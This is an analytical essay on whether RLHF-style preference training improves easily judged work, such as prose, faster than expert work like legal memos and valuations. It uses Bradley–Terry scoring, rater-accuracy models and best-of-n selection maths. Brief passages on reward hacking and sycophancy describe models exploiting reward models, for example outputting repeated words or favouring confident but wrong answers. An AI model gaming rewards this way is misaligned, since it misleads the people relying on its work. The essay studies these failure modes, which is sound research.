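# Does preference training advance capabilities unevenly according to how easily each domain is evaluated?

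## Preference training and the prediction about uneven progress

Preference training is one stage in making a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Raters mark which of two answers to the same question they prefer, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn raw text predictors into usable assistants from 2022 on.

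Preference training depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. Most readers can probably tell a clear paragraph from a muddled one, but far fewer could tell whether a legal memo has missed the controlling case or whether a company valuation uses a sensible discount rate. The prediction is that preference training should improve a model's prose faster than its legal or financial work, because ordinary raters can reward good prose more reliably. This prediction rests on several separate claims, some much less certain than others.

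### From web text to an assistant

The first stage, pretraining, has traditionally taken most of the computing power. The developer runs a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, through a neural network and adjusts its internal numbers so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) more accurately. The resulting "base model" holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained many open models, gives an example in the *RLHF Book* (2026). Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with executive orders, a gambling statute and calendar trivia, much as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences.

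In the next stage, imitation, developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, as in pretraining. This teaches the question-and-answer format and some basic skills, but somebody has to write the good answers. In the third stage, preference training, raters only have to choose between answers. This stage also trains the model on whole answers rather than individual tokens, and the model learns what to avoid from the rejected ones.

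OpenAI established the standard method for preference training with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring 40 contractors based on a screening test. They used about 13,000 prompts for the imitation stage, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for the final optimisation. Open-ended writing, such as a short story, made up 45.6% of the comparison prompts, and brainstorming made up 11.2%. These categories describe the form of a request rather than its subject, so they don't show how many prompts concerned law or finance.

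Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the base model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Both results measure how often raters prefer an answer, which is also what InstructGPT was trained to increase.

### How a choice becomes a score

Preference training starts with two answers to one prompt and a rater's choice between them. The choice shows only that the rater preferred one answer to the other. Both answers may be correct, or both wrong, as the *RLHF Book* points out, and the model can still learn from the comparison.

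To turn many such choices into scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$ and ties the scores to the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The chance that A is preferred depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give even odds, a one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

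The formula can also convert choices into scores, which gives a first reason to expect uneven progress. In an invented example, raters pick the better of two poems 80% of the time and the sounder of two company valuations 55% of the time. The better poem then scores 1.39 points higher than the other poem, while the sounder valuation scores only 0.20 points higher than its rival. Even if the sounder valuation were far better, its lead would still be 0.20, because the formula uses only the raters' choices.

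Giving each answer a single score is a simplification. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists ways real preferences break the assumptions behind it: they change while people are labelling, depend on framing, can be circular on complex material (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and combine several qualities into one number. He still regards the formula as a useful approximation that often works well in practice.

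Raters cannot score every answer that a model produces in training, so developers build a substitute for them. This reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each pair in the data, training reduces the quantity

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function on the right of the Bradley–Terry formula. The quantity is 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. Reducing it across thousands of pairs pulls the scores into line with the raters' choices, mistakes included.

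Optimisation comes last. The language model generates answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective in a form close to this:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

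Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model at the start. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from their starting values, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those in its training data, so its scores become unreliable if the model in training drifts too far. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

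A low $\beta$ means strong optimisation pressure, which magnifies differences in the scores. The invented poems and valuations illustrate this if the starting model was equally likely to produce either member of each pair. With $\beta$ at 1, the best attainable model reproduces the raters' odds of 4 to 1 for the better poem and about 1.2 to 1 for the sounder valuation. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the odds become 256 to 1 and about 2.2 to 1.

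Lowering $\beta$ further would help the valuations too, so random error among raters slows improvement without preventing it. An error that most raters share is worse. If 70% of them prefer the more confident valuation whatever its merits, training with the same $\beta$ of 0.25 makes the model favour that valuation by about 30 to 1.

### Other sources of reward

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. The best model under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Rearranging this solution expresses the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between two answers. A developer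 can therefore train the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones, with larger adjustments where the model ranks the pair wrongly. This saves a good deal of engineering but doesn't change the prediction, because all the information about quality still comes from the raters.

Verifiable-reward training replaces the rater with an automatic check, such as unit tests for a program, an answer key or a proof checker, which decides whether an answer earns its reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) argue that an automatic check favours bad answers when somebody has specified it wrongly, whereas a reward learned in preference training favours them because of a bias in the people who supplied the comparisons, which debugging the code will not remove.

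Rubric grading falls between the two. Experts write a list of criteria for a task, and a person or a model then marks an answer against each one. Expert judgement goes mainly into writing the list, so a lawyer, for example, doesn't have to judge every comparison. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) tests expert rubrics as a source of reward and reports that the strongest model met every criterion on only 40.4% of tasks, while five models stayed below 5%. Meeting every criterion is a strict standard. The item-by-item marks are the useful part for training because they show which requirements an answer failed, whereas a preference shows only that the answer lost.

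Developers now mix these methods. The Tülu 3 recipe used about a million imitation examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with automatic checks. The final training round for DeepSeek's R1, the model that made verifiable-reward training famous, combined automatic checks with preference-based reward models. Comparing two released models therefore shows the joint effect of several kinds of training.

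### Where the prediction comes from

Paul Christiano's 2017 work with colleagues on Atari games introduced the modern form of preference training. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he distinguished goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading someone or reducing reported crime, from the harder-to-measure goals they stand in for, such as helping that person work out what is true or preventing crime. Trial and error works on easily measured goals because each attempt gives a clear result. Christiano argued that people already find these goals easier to pursue, and that machine learning "will widen the gap" by searching through vast numbers of strategies.

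Christiano was writing about the direction of whole societies. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* restates his story as a form of differential progress, in which easily measured goals get optimised well past the point where they track what people want, and questions whether this is likely enough to worry about. The prediction about prose and law is narrower and easier to test. It compares professional domains and assumes that the gap between what raters can see and what matters is larger in some than in others.

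In *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, traced the problem to the reward model. He imagined training AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, by asking people which of two board positions they preferred. The reward model would learn a "vibe check", a proxy for what looks good to people. This proxy might be misleading, and the optimiser would soon find absurd positions that happened to score well. He wrote that language models have the same problem. After too many training steps, a model may start answering prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model for some reason scores it highly.

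Karpathy nonetheless thought preference training worth doing. An ordinary rater who would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips can pick one that looks good from several candidates. This is also the usual argument for the method. Lambert's talk *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* says that many goals are easy for people to judge but hard to write down as an exact reward function. Legal memos and valuations may not be easy to judge, however, and researchers have often left assumptions about raters' judgment unexamined. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of the major papers on preference training, most of which did not report in their methods sections how often raters agreed with one another. Even high agreement would not establish accuracy, since raters can agree on a mistake.

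### Five premises

The prediction breaks down into these claims:

1. Preference training raises whatever raters reward.
2. Lay raters, people without professional training in the subject, judge prose accurately and judge law or company valuation poorly.
3. Where raters cannot judge the substance, the reward goes to surface features such as confidence.
4. Gains stay in the domain where raters rewarded them.
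5. Preference training is a large enough part of progress for the difference to show in benchmarks.

The prediction does not depend on the third premise, although that premise is the most alarming. Random error alone would make legal work improve more slowly, as in the example of the valuations. If the third premise is also true, the outcome is worse, because legal answers grow more persuasive without becoming more correct.

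The argument depends more on the fourth premise, because if the training that makes a model write a better essay also makes it write a better memo, uneven ratings need not produce uneven abilities. The InstructGPT results give some reason to expect such transfer. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. But a model that can follow instructions about code may still get the law wrong. Approval can also evidently rise while measured skill falls. The same training lowered scores on some public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, although the team greatly reduced these losses by mixing pretraining text back in.

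The fifth premise initially looks the weakest. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, with a "smaller bump in capabilities." Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, says model development focused on preference training in 2022 and on verifiable-reward training in 2025. Karpathy, in a review of 2025 that Willison quotes on his weblog, attributes most of that year's capability progress to verifiable-reward training. The later stages of training still matter. Lambert reports that OLMoE, a small open model, went from an average of 35 to 48 on popular benchmarks when its makers changed only the training after pretraining. They revised every later stage, so these figures don't isolate the effect of preference training.

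If verifiable-reward training does dominate, it could explain uneven progress instead of preference training. Karpathy argued in *Verifiability* (2025) that tasks with an automatic check improve fastest, while creative and strategic work lags. The AI researcher Jason Wei's "verifier's law" similarly ties how easily AI learns a task to how easily a solution can be checked. Under both Karpathy's account and the preference account, code should improve faster than law, so a wide lead for code over law is poor evidence about preference training. Comparing prose with law is more informative, because lay readers can judge prose but no program can check it. Prose should improve faster than law under the preference account, whereas creative writing is among the areas that lag under Karpathy's.

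### What would count against the prediction

The cleanest test would start from one model and train it on lay raters' choices in prose, law and valuation, with the same number of comparisons and the same penalty for drifting from the original model in each domain. Experts would then grade the answers without knowing which came from the trained model. The prediction would be wrong if the legal memos and valuations improved as much as the prose, or if training on prose comparisons alone improved the legal work just as much.

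Benchmark trends give weaker evidence in either direction. Law might keep pace with prose because developers paid lawyers to write rubrics, which would refute the fifth premise but not the first four. It might fall behind because good legal work rarely appears on the public web. Lambert argues in *Lecture 12* that benchmarks also reflect the training goals of their era: those of 2022 and 2023 concentrated on basic knowledge and chat style, while GDPval, a recent test of professional work, uses tasks from experts with an average of 14 years in their industries. A shift in reported progress from chat to professional work could therefore be partly due to a change in what people measured.

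The prediction would be refuted only if lawyers who look up the citations rated legal memos more highly than before. Rising approval from lay raters would not be enough, even if it rose as fast for memos as for essays, because the third premise leads us to expect that.

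## What makes work easy to judge and what counts as improvement

"Ease of evaluation" is a loose phrase, and the prediction about prose and law depends on which meaning it has. At least five properties of a task affect how easily somebody can judge the result:

- agreement, or how often two raters reach the same verdict
- rater accuracy, or how closely verdicts follow the true quality of the work
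- the time and money that each verdict costs
- the delay before events reveal whether the work was good
- whether an agreed truth exists for a verdict to match

The prediction is mainly about rater accuracy. Researchers more often report agreement, because they can calculate it without knowing which answer is right.

### Agreement without accuracy, and disagreement without error

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Labelling teams often treat agreement among raters as their main sign of quality and keep the majority's label as a stand-in for the truth. Harvey and colleagues object that raters may agree because they all misread the concept or followed an unclear instruction in the same way.

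A bias that raters share can increase their agreement while reducing their accuracy, as a hypothetical example shows. If two raters each pick the better answer 80% of the time and err independently, they agree in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). If instead 90% of raters favour the more confident answer regardless of its merits, and that answer is the worse one, two raters agree 82% of the time, although each is right only 10% of the time.

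Agreement between experts should be interpreted with the same caution. In *GDPval* (2025), the test of professional work, experts comparing work from their own occupation agreed with one another 71% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and the experts erred independently, that rate would imply an accuracy of about 82%. The agreement rate does not show whether either condition holds.

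Model judges can agree closely too. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared the labels that people and language models gave the same items in an astronomy pilot. The human raters barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two frontier models from different companies reached 0.60, and every pair of models agreed more closely than any model did with a person. A developer who looked only at agreement would choose the models as judges, with no evidence that their labels were correct.

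Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of answers. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The team then read samples of these disagreements to find the causes. Differences over length played a part in 38% and 44% of them, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%. In one example, the two answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long, and raters could reasonably prefer either.

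Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models, which give each answer a single score, on these data. When raters were split, the models still scored one answer above the other by about as much as when raters agreed, even if training included every individual vote. Preference training on these scores would push a model toward one taste. The team also trained reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer, and these were better at distinguishing pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly found, in one case study, that much of the disagreement came from lasting differences between individual raters rather than random slips.

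When readers disagree about prose, their judgments aren't necessarily inaccurate. If good prose is whatever a given reader enjoys, two readers can disagree and both be right. But if good prose is what trained writers consider well crafted, lay readers might agree with each other and still be wrong, and only studies of both groups can show whether they are.

### Cost, delay and missing truths

In *GDPval*, experts took more than an hour on average to make each comparison. At an hour each, one expert working full-time would need more than 16 years to make one comparison for every prompt used for comparisons in InstructGPT's training. The same number of comparisons would take about 14 weeks if each took a minute, a plausible time for judging the tone of a short email. Accurate expert raters may therefore still supply too few judgements to train on.

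Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, combine cost and delay in a formula for the cost of verifying a piece of work:

$$c_H = w(S)\cdot\frac{t}{S}$$

Here $t$ is the time until the result proves right or wrong, $S$ is the checker's experience, and $w(S)$ is the wage for that level of experience. The delay runs from milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches to years for a venture investment. Catalini and colleagues count it as a cost because the person who approved the work remains responsible for any undiscovered error. Experience shortens the effective wait, since a veteran can often foresee the outcome, but veterans also earn more. If a checker has twice the experience and earns three times the wage, verification costs 50% more.

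They assume the formula in their model rather than estimating it from data, and it has no separate term for rater accuracy. They point out that the first widely adopted AI products were in chat, images and short code, which people can check in seconds. That fits their account, though these may also just have been what early models did well.

Some work has no agreed truth to wait for. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, separates missing information from matters of taste. Let $H(Y)$ be the uncertainty about the target answer before anyone sees the prompt, and $I(X;Y)$ the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. Majumdar defines a "reliability ceiling" and divides the shortfall below 1 into two parts:

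$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}, \qquad 1-R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

More information could close $\delta_r$, as further tests can settle a medical diagnosis, but it can't close $\delta_u$, which depends on subjective matters with no fixed value. Suppose a task starts with 10 bits of uncertainty, the prompt removes 6, and extra documents could remove 3 more. The ceiling is then 0.6 without the documents and 0.9 with them, and the remaining 0.1 can't be closed. Majumdar classifies formal proofs as having no shortfall, diagnoses as having only $\delta_r$, and creative writing as always having some $\delta_u$.

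As evidence, Majumdar notes that top scores are well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks and have levelled off on nearly all of them, whereas scores on mathematics benchmarks with exact checks levelled off near perfect. Noisy grading could produce the same pattern. The ceiling also limits how closely a model can match a particular target, while a writer needs to produce only one of the many stories that readers would enjoy. A permanent shortfall therefore doesn't show that preference training cannot improve fiction.

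### Verifier's law

Jason Wei's verifier's law is broader than the prediction about preference training. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), lists five criteria that make a task easy to verify, and so easy to train AI on:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check follows the quality of the solution closely.
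5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

Wei calls the first criterion "objective truth" but defines it as agreement, so it conflates two properties that differed in the example of the invented raters above. The fourth criterion is the closest to rater accuracy.

A task can be hard to do and easy to check, like a sudoku, or about equally hard to do and to check, like adding two 900-digit numbers. It can also be harder to check than to do. Wei's examples are fact-checking an essay, which may take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet, which takes years even though proposing one takes a moment. The essay example complicates any simple contrast between prose and expert work, because a reader who can judge an essay's style in a few minutes may need days to find out whether it is true.

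People can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, so its place on Wei's scale depends partly on how much of this work they have done. An answer key lets someone check the solution to a hard mathematics problem with a quick comparison, and good test cases spare a programmer from reading every line. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a similar approach for law, in which a language model suggests each step of an analysis and a formal verifier accepts or rejects it. Somebody would first have to translate the relevant law into formal rules, which would be hard for a standard such as "reasonable care".

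Verifier's law covers every kind of check, so it ranks tasks differently from the lay-versus-expert prediction. Formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line, come near the top of Wei's ranking. Most lay raters could not follow such proofs, so preference training with lay raters should help very little with them. Short stories fail Wei's first criterion, but lay raters can say which of two they enjoyed more, so this training should help more with stories.

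Wei supports the law by noting that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also says that a benchmark failing the first four criteria would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because if researchers mostly build tests for tasks that are easy to check, benchmark results show little about how fast AI improved at other tasks. *Benchmarking Real Work* makes the same complaint about tests of how long a task AI can complete. It argues that existing evaluations include too few fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks whose goal is unclear or whose success is hard to check.

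### Goods that buyers take on trust

Economists studied a version of this problem long before language models existed. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality the buyer learns by using them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after use.

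Car repair is the standard example. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out that the owner can see whether the car runs again but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This is consistent with the idea that patients who can judge the advice receive different treatment.

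Economists use the term "credence good" in two ways, according to *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). Some use it for goods whose buyers don't know what they need but notice how well the result serves them. Others use it for goods whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase, such as organic food. A legal memo can be a credence good in both senses. The client may not know which legal question matters, and checking the answer means paying a second lawyer.

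Dulleck and colleagues ran a market experiment with 936 participants. Letting buyers choose among sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but it did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable for inadequate work. Without liability, sellers often supplied too little. Preference training similarly relies on the choices of people who may not know what they received. The comparison is limited because sellers in the experiment profited from cheating, while a language model has no costs to save, but in both cases choice alone is a weak control on quality that the chooser cannot see.

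### Five kinds of work

The table compares five kinds of work on these properties. Lay people can judge the email and much of the story, experts judge the clause and the valuation, and a computer checks the proof. The comparisons are approximate and not based on measurements.

| Work | Main judge | Time per verdict | When events settle the matter | Agreed truth | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
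| Tone of an email | Lay readers | Seconds | Days, when the recipient replies | Partly; recipients differ | Search |
| Short story | Lay readers for enjoyment, trained writers for craft | Minutes | Never | No | Experience |
| Contract clause | Lawyers | Minutes to hours | Years, if a dispute arises | Mostly | Credence |
| Company valuation | Valuation specialists | Hours | Years, and then only roughly | Yes for arithmetic, less so for forecasts | Credence |
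| Formal proof | Proof checker | Usually seconds or minutes | At once | Yes | Search, given a checker |

Most real tasks mix several kinds of judgement. A lay reader can say whether a contract clause is clear, and a program can check that it uses its defined terms consistently, but a lawyer has to judge whether a court would enforce it. A proof checker can confirm that a formal proof establishes the statement as written, but a mathematician has to decide whether that statement captures the intended theorem. For company valuations, *Precision Proactivity* (2025) gave specialists a rubric with 101 subtasks, some of which are presumably much easier to check than others.

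### Translation as a measured case

Translation is one task that both lay people and professionals have judged. The best study, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), dates from when machine translation was much weaker, but its findings about raters are still useful. It used ten sets of translations in each of two language pairs, some by people and some by machines. Professional translators who could see the full document marked every error, and the researchers gave most major errors five points and most minor ones one.

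In Chinese-to-English translation, the professionals' error scores placed one human translation second out of ten versions. Crowd workers in the original competition had ranked it last of the nine they rated. But they compared each version with a reference translation instead of the Chinese source, so the two rankings differed in method as well as raters.

Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and professionals rate translations on the same scale from 0 to 6, which makes the comparison fairer. For English-to-German, the crowd's average scores ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, a spread four times as wide. Professionals rated one human translation, a deliberately free paraphrase, above every machine translation, but the crowd ranked it fifth, below two machine translations. The team took this as support for the view that crowd workers prefer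 literal translations that are easy to rate.

A common summary is that lay raters notice fluency more than accuracy, while professionals notice accuracy. The error counts make this plausible. In Chinese-to-English, the machine translations had 1.1 times the human translations' penalty for fluency errors, but 1.5 times their penalty for accuracy errors. A reader who noticed only the quality of the English would have had little reason to prefer the human versions. But nobody asked the crowd workers which errors they had noticed, so this evidence is indirect.

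The professionals were also imperfect judges. Their simple scores and their detailed error marking ranked whole systems in mostly the same order, but the two methods had a correlation of only about 0.5 on individual passages. The passage-level result is more relevant here because preference training learns from individual comparisons. Many automatic measures of translation quality matched the professionals' rankings better than the competition's human ratings did. A program can therefore judge better than lay people even where it cannot prove an answer correct.

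Reported progress in machine translation has depended partly on who judged the translations and how much of the surrounding text they could see. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) re-examined a 2018 claim that a machine had matched professional translators, and questioned the choice of raters, the lack of surrounding text and how the reference translations were made.

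### Capability, performance and approval

"Improvement" can mean a gain in capability, performance or approval. Capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions, such as many attempts and a reliable way to pick the best. Performance is what it does in ordinary use, usually on the first attempt. Approval is how often raters accept or prefer its output.

Training can greatly improve performance without adding capability. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of legal question correctly 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, 50 of them will include at least one correct answer 92% of the time, and a lawyer could find it. Training might then raise first-attempt accuracy to 60% by making the model produce the correct answer more often. Users would benefit greatly, even though the model could already reach the answer. Preference training can achieve this only if raters recognise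 the correct answer when it appears, so rater accuracy matters even for abilities a model already has.

The prediction is easiest to defend as a claim about performance, because a before-and-after test on first attempts can show that preference training improved prose more than legal work, but not whether the training created an ability or brought out an existing one.

Approval is an imperfect measure of quality, and how imperfect depends on the domain. If an email is meant to have a tone that its recipients like, their approval measures its success almost directly. A client's approval of a contract clause is much weaker evidence of whether the clause will hold up in court.

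Comparing gains in approval across domains is also misleading, even if raters make only random errors. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons in which raters pick the better answer, and $q$ the share in which the new model's answer really is better than the old one's. The new model's observed win rate is then

$$w = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

Suppose a new model's output is better than the old model's in 80% of comparisons, for both poems and valuations. Raters who are right 80% of the time about poems will prefer the new model 68% of the time. Raters who are right 55% of the time about valuations will prefer it only 53% of the time. Approval ratings would then appear to confirm that training improves easily judged work more, even though the real gains were identical.

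Somebody who knew $a$ could solve the formula for $q$, but the answer would be unreliable if the raters were poor. A two-point error in the observed win rate shifts the estimate for poems by about 3 points and the estimate for valuations by 20. If the raters share a bias, the correction is invalid. Approval of valuations could then rise as fast as approval of poems just because the valuations were worded more confidently, and the chart would appear to refute the prediction even though it was true.

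Expert raters reduce these problems but leave others. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reuses the *GDPval* tasks, cautions that comparing work with an expert's version measures only relative quality, and that the expert's version may itself contain errors. Scoring work only as pass or fail can also hide progress. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, 12 models from a three-year span attempted the same research-reproduction task. The results seemed to show a sudden new ability, but finer scoring revealed a steady trend that had begun years earlier. Similarly, a test that scores a valuation only as usable or unusable could show no progress even as models got more of its parts right.

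## Why rater accuracy should set the pace of improvement

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes several answers to one prompt, a rater scores them, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest score. Like preference training, this method favours highly rated answers, but it is simpler because it leaves the model unchanged. The effect of rater accuracy is also easier to work out.

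### Picking the best of sixteen

Let $s$ be the spread (standard deviation) of true quality among the model's answers to a prompt, and let $r$ be rater accuracy, the correlation between ratings and quality. If both follow a bell curve, an answer rated one standard deviation above average will typically be only $r \times s$ better than average. Rater error accounts for the rest of its high rating. The top-rated of $n$ answers has a rating about $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected gain in quality is therefore

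$$\text{gain} = r \times s \times m_n$$

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this formula and identifies it with the breeder's equation from genetics. A farmer who chooses breeding cows by an unreliable measure of milk yield makes slow progress for the same reason.

With two answers, $m_n$ is 0.56, and with 16 it is about 1.77. The accuracies below are illustrative assumptions unless a named study measured them. If $r$ is 0.7 for essays, picking the best-rated of 16 raises expected quality by 1.24 spreads, enough to beat 89% of the model's ordinary essays. If $r$ is 0.2 for company valuations, the gain is 0.35 spreads, which beats only 64% of its ordinary valuations. The essays gain 3.5 times as much because $r$ is 3.5 times as high.

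The same assumptions convert $r$ into the chance $p$ that a rater picks the better of two answers:

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to 75% and a correlation of 0.2 to 56%.

Generating more answers does little to make up for poor accuracy, because $m_n$ grows slowly. Going from 8 answers to 1,024 multiplies it by only 2.3. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge who picks the better of two candidates 61.5% of the time would need 907 candidates to match a judge with 79.4% accuracy and eight candidates. For the valuations to gain as much as the essays, the developer would need more than a billion valuations per prompt. The bell-curve assumption is unreliable at such extremes, but the gap is clearly too wide to close by generating more valuations.

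### Accuracy within a single prompt

A perfect rater would gain $s \times m_n$, so a rater with accuracy $r$ should capture a share $r$ of that gain. Landesberg (2026) tested this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, with GPT-5 as the rater. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores supplied with the data. Within a prompt, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.27 with the reference scores, and its choices captured 21% of the possible gain. Ties explain much of the shortfall, since GPT-5 gave identical scores to about two-thirds of pairs.

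In a smaller test of five model judges, the most accurate had a correlation of 0.70 and captured 69% of the gain, while the least accurate had a correlation of 0.23 and captured 19%. The results support the formula, but they don't show how accurate lay people are, because the raters were all language models.

GPT-5's correlation was higher, at 0.47, across all prompts together. Most of the variation in the reference scores came from differences between prompts, and GPT-5 could often identify the prompts that had drawn generally poor answers. That ability doesn't help with choosing among answers to one prompt. Studies of lay raters can mislead in the same way. A reader who scores memos on simple questions higher than memos on hard ones may show a decent correlation across all the memos, yet be unable to choose between two memos on the same question.

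The form of the judgement also matters. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare two answers directly instead of scoring each alone, the share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 61% on the same 7,000 pairs. Some of these pairs were easy by design, which inflates both figures. Preference training usually uses direct comparisons, so accuracy figures based on separate scores may understate what the same raters could contribute to it.

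### Random error and shared bias

Averaging over several raters helps if their errors are independent. The average of $k$ raters, each with accuracy $r$, has accuracy

$$r_k = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/k}}$$

Averaging the scores of 25 raters whose individual accuracy is 0.2 gives an accuracy of about 0.71. Picking the best of 16 valuations would then gain 1.26 spreads instead of 0.35. That is slightly more than the essays gain with a single rater. A reward model trained on many people's choices does some of this averaging, so a developer can overcome random error by paying for more comparisons.

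Averaging cannot remove a bias that raters share. Suppose they all like a confident tone, so that once their individual errors cancel, the averaged rating is 0.2 times quality plus 0.4 times confidence. Suppose also that quality and confidence vary independently and have equal spreads. However many raters the developer adds, accuracy cannot pass

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.4^2}} \approx 0.45$$

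The table shows how accuracy grows in each case when a single rater starts at 0.2.

| Raters averaged | Accuracy, independent errors only | Accuracy, shared liking for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.45 |

With unlimited biased raters, picking the best of 16 valuations raises their quality by 0.79 spreads, more than it would with a single rater. It also makes their tone more confident by 1.58 spreads, twice the gain in quality.

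The bias also makes raters agree more. Ratings from any two biased raters would correlate at 0.20, compared with 0.04 for two raters who make only independent errors.

How much harm the bias does depends on how confidence correlates with quality in the model's valuations. If the correlation is 0.5, the bias toward confidence helps, and the accuracy limit rises from 0.45 to 0.76. If the correlation is −0.5, perhaps because careful valuations contain more caveats, selection doesn't improve quality at all, and a stronger negative correlation makes quality fall.

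### From selection to training

Preference training changes the model's probabilities instead of picking one answer, but a similar rule applies. Shapira and colleagues derived it in order to explain sycophancy, and it covers any measurable trait $g$ of an answer, including quality. Writing $R$ for the reward, and keeping $\beta$ as the weight on the penalty for drift, the rule for weak optimisation is

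$$\text{change in average } g \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g, R)}{\beta}$$

The covariance measures how much the trait and the reward vary together across the starting model's answers to a prompt. Training weights each answer's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is large, this factor is close to $1 + R/\beta$, so answers with above-average rewards become slightly more common and shift the average trait toward their own.

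For quality, the covariance equals $r \times s$ times the spread of the rewards, so rater accuracy has the same role as in selection. In the biased-rater example, the covariance is 0.2 for quality and 0.4 for confidence, so training, like selection, raises confidence twice as much as quality.

Shapira and colleagues also give an exact rule for picking the highest-reward answer out of $N$:

$$\text{change in average } g = N\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, U^{N-1})$$

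Here $U$ is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the given one. An answer wins if the other $N-1$ answers all score lower, which happens with probability $U^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ answers could win, so selection multiplies each answer's original probability by $N U^{N-1}$. With 16 answers, this factor is about 14 at the 99th percentile and 0.0005 at the median, and only answers in the top 17% become more common.

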